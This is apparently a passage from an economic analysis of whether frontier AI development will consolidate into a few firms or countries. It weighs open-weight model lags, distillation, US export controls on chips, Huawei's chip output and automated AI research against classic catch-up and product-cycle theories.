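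If that succeeds, it weakens their argument that the frontier will stay competitive, because a newcomer with an equally good model would no longer win the customers. Switching may already be rarer than it looks. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. However, an application can use one model at a time and still change it often, as Zhang and colleagues observed.

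There is better evidence that followers can improve quickly. Raman and colleagues found that when developers released new models, trailing the leader by 10 more points in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what every firm can charge, even if they never win much of the market. Low prices keep pressure on the leaders but also make it harder for new firms to pay for training, so they are evidence both for and against a shrinking number of leading firms.

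Many investors are betting on several winners. One who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant laboratory would be the bigger worry (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). The investor gains if both companies survive, so this opinion is weak evidence that they will.

### Signs that would tell a shakeout from turnover

Growing use doesn't rule out a shakeout. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, but output usually grew during earlier shakeouts too. The number of companies that still train competitive models of their own is a better indicator. If only 12 of the 24 in the table still did so by 2029, and few others had replaced the rest, that would be a shakeout, even if the other 12 names survived on products built with someone else's model.

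An earlier test is whether any start-up founded after 2023 reaches the frontier by 2028, which would show that new firms could still enter. If the only newcomers were companies like Xiaomi and Meituan, which can pay for training with money from their other businesses, entry would be narrowing as it did before earlier shakeouts.

Changes in first place are weak evidence of turnover when they stay within the same small group. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic overtook one another every few months for years, the persistence forecast would be wrong about the leading company but right about the leading three. Continued turnover in the stronger sense would require a company outside the group, perhaps Meta or Moonshot, to take the overall lead and keep it through several rounds of new models.

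A fall in investment would provide the best evidence on whether only a few AI firms will survive. If small developers stopped training models and their researchers moved to the largest companies, the case for a few survivors would be much stronger. If small developers kept training models with cheaper methods while the leaders cut back, AI would look more like memory chips in the 1980s, when Samsung gained on larger rivals by investing through a slump.

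## Whether AI meets the conditions under which the models worked

Samsung gained on its rivals during slumps partly because equipment makers would sell it the same machines they sold to everyone else. Chinese AI developers don't have that kind of access, because the American government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. How far AI can be compared with an earlier industry depends on differences like this. Catch-up theory works when know-how reaches the follower. The product cycle works when a design has settled and cost determines where production takes place. Leapfrogging depends on a new technology for which the leader's experience is little help, and the persistence forecast is safest when leading makes it easier to stay ahead.

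### How fast know-how reaches followers

Vernon assumed that firms in advanced countries have equal access to science, which is nearly true of AI. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that much of the basic research on language models appeared in public papers and code, and that most top models therefore have very similar designs. For example, the Chinese start-ups Baichuan and 01.AI used the architecture of Meta's open Llama models.

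Developers still took a long time to reproduce GPT-3. Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size after ten months. The first that anyone could freely download was BLOOM, which an international group of researchers published in July 2022, two years after GPT-3's release. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper, so secrecy explains little of the delay. Few organisations could then pay for so much computing, and few engineers had managed training on that scale.

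OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, its first reasoning model, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek still released a comparable open-weight model, R1, within months and published its fairly simple training method. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured such lags on a single scale. He used Epoch AI's method for measuring the gap between countries, but replaced American models with closed ones and counted from the day a model's weights became public.

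| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 2026 | 175 |

R1's lag of 130 days is exactly the time between OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the release of R1. Reproduction became much faster between 2020 and 2024, but the lag has shown no clear trend since. Llama 3.1 was about as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. Two of the five models are American, so the table measures how fast know-how spreads between companies as well as between countries.

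Epoch AI found that, from January 2026 onward, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A follower four months behind might therefore need about eight months to reach the leader's current level.

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that open-weight models would catch up with the frontier on that date. Dborin did not believe the result, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a related index, which was closer to that steady gap than to the zero gap the trend predicted.

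The lag also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to comparing models from different years on one set of tests, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. The claim about R1 is probably too harsh, but the comparison means that a three-month lag in 2026 may matter more to the leaders' business than the same lag did in 2024.

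### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is one reason followers can move so quickly. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival's model may have failed hundreds of times during training before it could solve a certain kind of problem, but the follower gets a worked solution from one query.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes distillation, smuggled chips and rented foreign computing as partial remedies for Chinese developers' shortage of computing power, and says new American rules could restrict all three. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there and most or all laboratories distil, including from one another. Know-how also flows from China to the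 United States. The American company Cursor presented as its own a programming model that turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

None of this establishes how many months distillation saves. But a follower can only distil from a model that already exists, which may explain why followers have stayed close without overtaking. A developer can still improve the copy by trial and error, as DeepSeek did with R1, so the limit isn't absolute. If American companies found a way to block distillation and the lag then grew to a year, that would be good evidence that the followers had depended on it.

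AI meets catch-up theory's condition for companies with enough skill and money. Brezis and colleagues assumed that little of what a leading country learns reaches other countries, and AI doesn't fit that assumption.

### Whether cost decides where AI is made

Vernon expected cost to determine where a product was made only after its design had settled. Graylin thinks AI models are already becoming a commodity, and points out that the most used model in Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Customers wouldn't pay those two companies so much if cheaper models were good enough for everything. The basic architecture has largely settled, but models still differ in performance enough to affect what customers buy.

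Mazarr (2026), in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, argues that China did well in solar cells and electric car batteries because these technologies were decades old and widely available, and a skilled second mover could make them better and more cheaply. Slow scientific progress also helps a second mover. Frontier AI has so far advanced too fast to resemble those industries, though older AI models that handle routine work may already resemble them.

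Chips are the largest cost of training and running models, and most of them go to the United States.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of AI supercomputers in a 2025 dataset | About 75% | 15% |
| Computing capacity of all kinds, 2026 | 46% | 21% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI and the second from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The third is an estimate by the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan, reported in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). His estimate covers general computing as well as AI, so it is a poor measure of who can train the largest models. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, citing Epoch AI's data, reports that the American share of new AI computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips, but many were less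 powerful.

China's plentiful and subsidised electricity isn't enough to attract AI computing, because the hardware costs much more than the power to run it. In an ordinary industry, such electricity might attract production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that, if trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Running at full power for a year, it would use about 79 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $6.3 billion at 8 cents each. The hardware, spread over five years, would cost $40 billion a year. On this rough calculation, halving the price of electricity would cut the combined bill by only about 7%, and a country that had to use much worse chips would lose far more than that.

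Better methods can replace a great deal of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its speculative estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released half a year earlier, is 5 × 10^26. The two models score nearly the same on Epoch's index, so by these estimates Moonshot matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computing. This helps explain why China is only months behind with a tenth of the world's AI computing power. But better methods don't put a follower in the lead, because the leaders can use the same savings to train better models.

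So cost does affect where AI is made, but mainly through the supply of good chips. Vernon's product cycle model took the supply of equipment for granted. When its home market grows, a Chinese company can't simply buy more of the best chips the way Vernon's washing-machine maker could order machinery for a plant in Italy.

### Whether export controls preserve the lead

Chris McGuire, a former American official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, can't catch the American company Nvidia and that the United States should keep the controls. Epoch AI supports the first claim. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as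 Huawei's, and it expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei has struggled partly because the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. In early 2025, SMIC was the only Chinese manufacturer able to make fairly advanced, 7-nanometre-class chips, according to MERICS. Huawei's chips also crashed often, and developers hesitated to move their models from Nvidia's mature software. The biggest obstacle now is high-bandwidth memory, in which Korean companies are strong. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign supplies of this memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

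These shortages have affected Chinese models. Rhodium Group notes that leading Chinese developers repeatedly name computing power as a main constraint, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though it accepts that they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. Meituan has since trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips.

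Opponents reply that the controls create the competitor they are supposed to stop. Graylin writes that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the rules, and that denying Chinese companies foreign chips pushes them towards domestic ones. The Chinese state is paying for substitutes through a national chip fund, whose three rounds MERICS puts at 683 billion yuan in all. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum Group reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, and predicts that China will stop depending on foreign AI chips in 2027 or 2028.

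The narrowing gap is weak evidence that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese models would have come with unlimited chips. Smuggling further complicates the comparison, because Chinese developers made some of their progress on chips that the controls were meant to keep out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a separate estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. Even so, Epoch AI judges in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that would close most of the gap with the big American cloud companies.

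Revenue growth is better evidence of substitution, since Huawei has gained customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But the fourteenfold growth started from a small base, and Huawei's output remains tiny compared with Nvidia's. The two arguments also concern different periods, since controls can hold Chinese developers back for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Graylin himself accepts that controls may buy time in a conflict.

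Beijing, as the buyer, seems to be making the same trade-off. In December 2025 the American government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than it had previously approved for China. The Chinese government then held back large-scale imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so on Epoch AI's figures this stockpile would add roughly 30% to China's computing power at the end of 2025.

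China protected its electric car makers in much the same way while their products were poor. The policy does more harm this time, because worse chips slow down the AI developers that the government also wants to take the lead, whereas a worse car mostly inconvenienced its buyer. Whether the policy succeeds depends on manufacturing. If Huawei is still producing only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, Futurum's forecast will have been wrong.

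### Whether a new method would strand the leaders

AI has had several changes of method since 2012, and the best-known ones show who introduced them and how the leading companies responded.

| Change | Introduced by | Response of the leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning for images, 2012 | University of Toronto | Google hired the researchers within a year |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | OpenAI built its GPT models on it |
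| Very large language models, 2020 | OpenAI | Google developed its own but was slow to offer a chatbot |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | OpenAI | Google and Anthropic followed within months |

Leading companies have sometimes missed a technological change. Google invented the transformer, but a much smaller company used it to build ChatGPT. For a while Google looked like Nokia, which also had the skills, the money and a profitable older business to protect. By the end of 2025, Google had the best AI model again. Its researchers, data centres and own AI chips were all useful for the new method, and in the leapfrogging model, a leader keeps its position when its experience carries over to the new technology.

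None of the four changes moved the lead to another country, and they don't look much like the opening the model describes for a poorer follower. The transformer was better at translation and cheaper to train than its rivals from the start, so nobody had to accept a worse product in return for later gains. Lower wages also give a follower little advantage when the main expense is chips. Deep learning fits the model a little better, because many researchers had dismissed neural networks before 2012, but the big technology companies had little invested in the older methods and switched quickly.

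A method that needed very few chips would be the obvious threat to the United States, but the country's data centres would lose their value only if extra computing stopped being useful. Otherwise, a company with ten times the chips could use the same method to build a still better model. There are hints that large savings in chips are possible. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, does about as well on several benchmarks, thanks to better selection of its training data.

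Those data centres also carry less risk of lock-in than Japan's investment in analogue television did, because MUSE equipment could do only one thing, while most AI chips can run almost any kind of neural network. A bigger danger would be a method that ran badly on Nvidia's chips but well on a type that China could make in quantity. Landini and colleagues' result on increasing returns suggests that a leader that hesitated could then fall behind fast. Such a method is possible, but there is little sign of one yet. On the evidence so far, a new method would probably change which company leads, but it gives little reason to expect the lead to move to another country.

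### Whether AI research feeds on itself

If AI systems do AI research, the company with the best system should improve faster than the rest. Rhodium Group reports that the leading laboratories are beginning to use their own models to speed up development of the next ones.

Suppose a model did a quarter of a laboratory's research work without any human time, and the rest took as long as before. The same staff could then do 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as much work. Over a year, that would add roughly four months of progress, about the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people would still need to check the model's work and experiments need chips as well as researchers.

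The gain from AI assistance would increase the leader's advantage only while followers lacked similar help. If followers get equally capable models a few months later, the gap widens for those months and then stays the same. For the gap to keep widening, the leader's AI assistance would have to keep improving, so that followers were always using a much weaker assistant.

AI models still fall short at much research work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate that work.

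Epoch AI studies frontier models but doesn't build them, so its test is only indirect evidence about the leading laboratories. Much of a laboratory's daily work is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a model could do much of that without being able to invent a new training method. So for now, automation probably speeds up the leaders' ordinary work more than it produces ideas that would stop competitors from catching up.

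Money already gives the leaders a more certain advantage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic add computing power faster than the world as a whole. Chinese developers have far less revenue, so they can't match this growth from sales. The advantage may weaken once the top laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, because they can then add computing power only as fast as manufacturers make more chips. Companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

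So a lead in AI makes it easier to stay ahead, as it did for Samsung in memory chips after 1993. This advantage has kept American companies in front, but so far it hasn't been strong enough for them to leave their competitors far behind.

### Whether being late is still an advantage

Yu, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Paradigm reconstruction and China's experience of the latecomer advantage*, argue that latecomers are losing their traditional advantages while the time needed to catch up is shrinking towards its theoretical limit. Industrial economies grew by adding energy and capital. In their account, an AI economy depends on data, algorithms and computing power, which governments treat as matters of national rivalry. They argue that a poor country can't rely on technology from abroad when the leading country may cut it off, and they cite the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as evidence.

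The first half of the argument is persuasive. The follower in Abramovitz's model could buy the best current machines, and Chinese developers often can't. Low-paid engineers should also be less of an advantage if AI takes over more of their work, because chips would then limit research more than salaries do. The second half fits the years up to 2025 better than those since. Reproduction times fell from two years for GPT-3 to about four months for o1, but the lags that Raschka and Dborin measured have not kept shrinking. The lags may be near a limit, but that limit could equally be temporary, set by the controls or by how quickly the leaders release new models.

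DeepSeek is the article's main example of successful catch-up. The journal received the article in March 2025, two months after R1 appeared. One striking success, chosen soon after it happened, shows that a latecomer can still get close to the frontier, but it is little evidence of how many others will or whether any will pass the leader.

They advise avoiding the leader's path by choosing different fields and setting technical standards early. China's policy is partly moving that way. Rhodium Group describes a government plan for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2029, and calls the targets vague and hard to quantify. China could meet them with models several months behind the American ones, since a factory rarely needs the world's most capable model to spot faulty parts.
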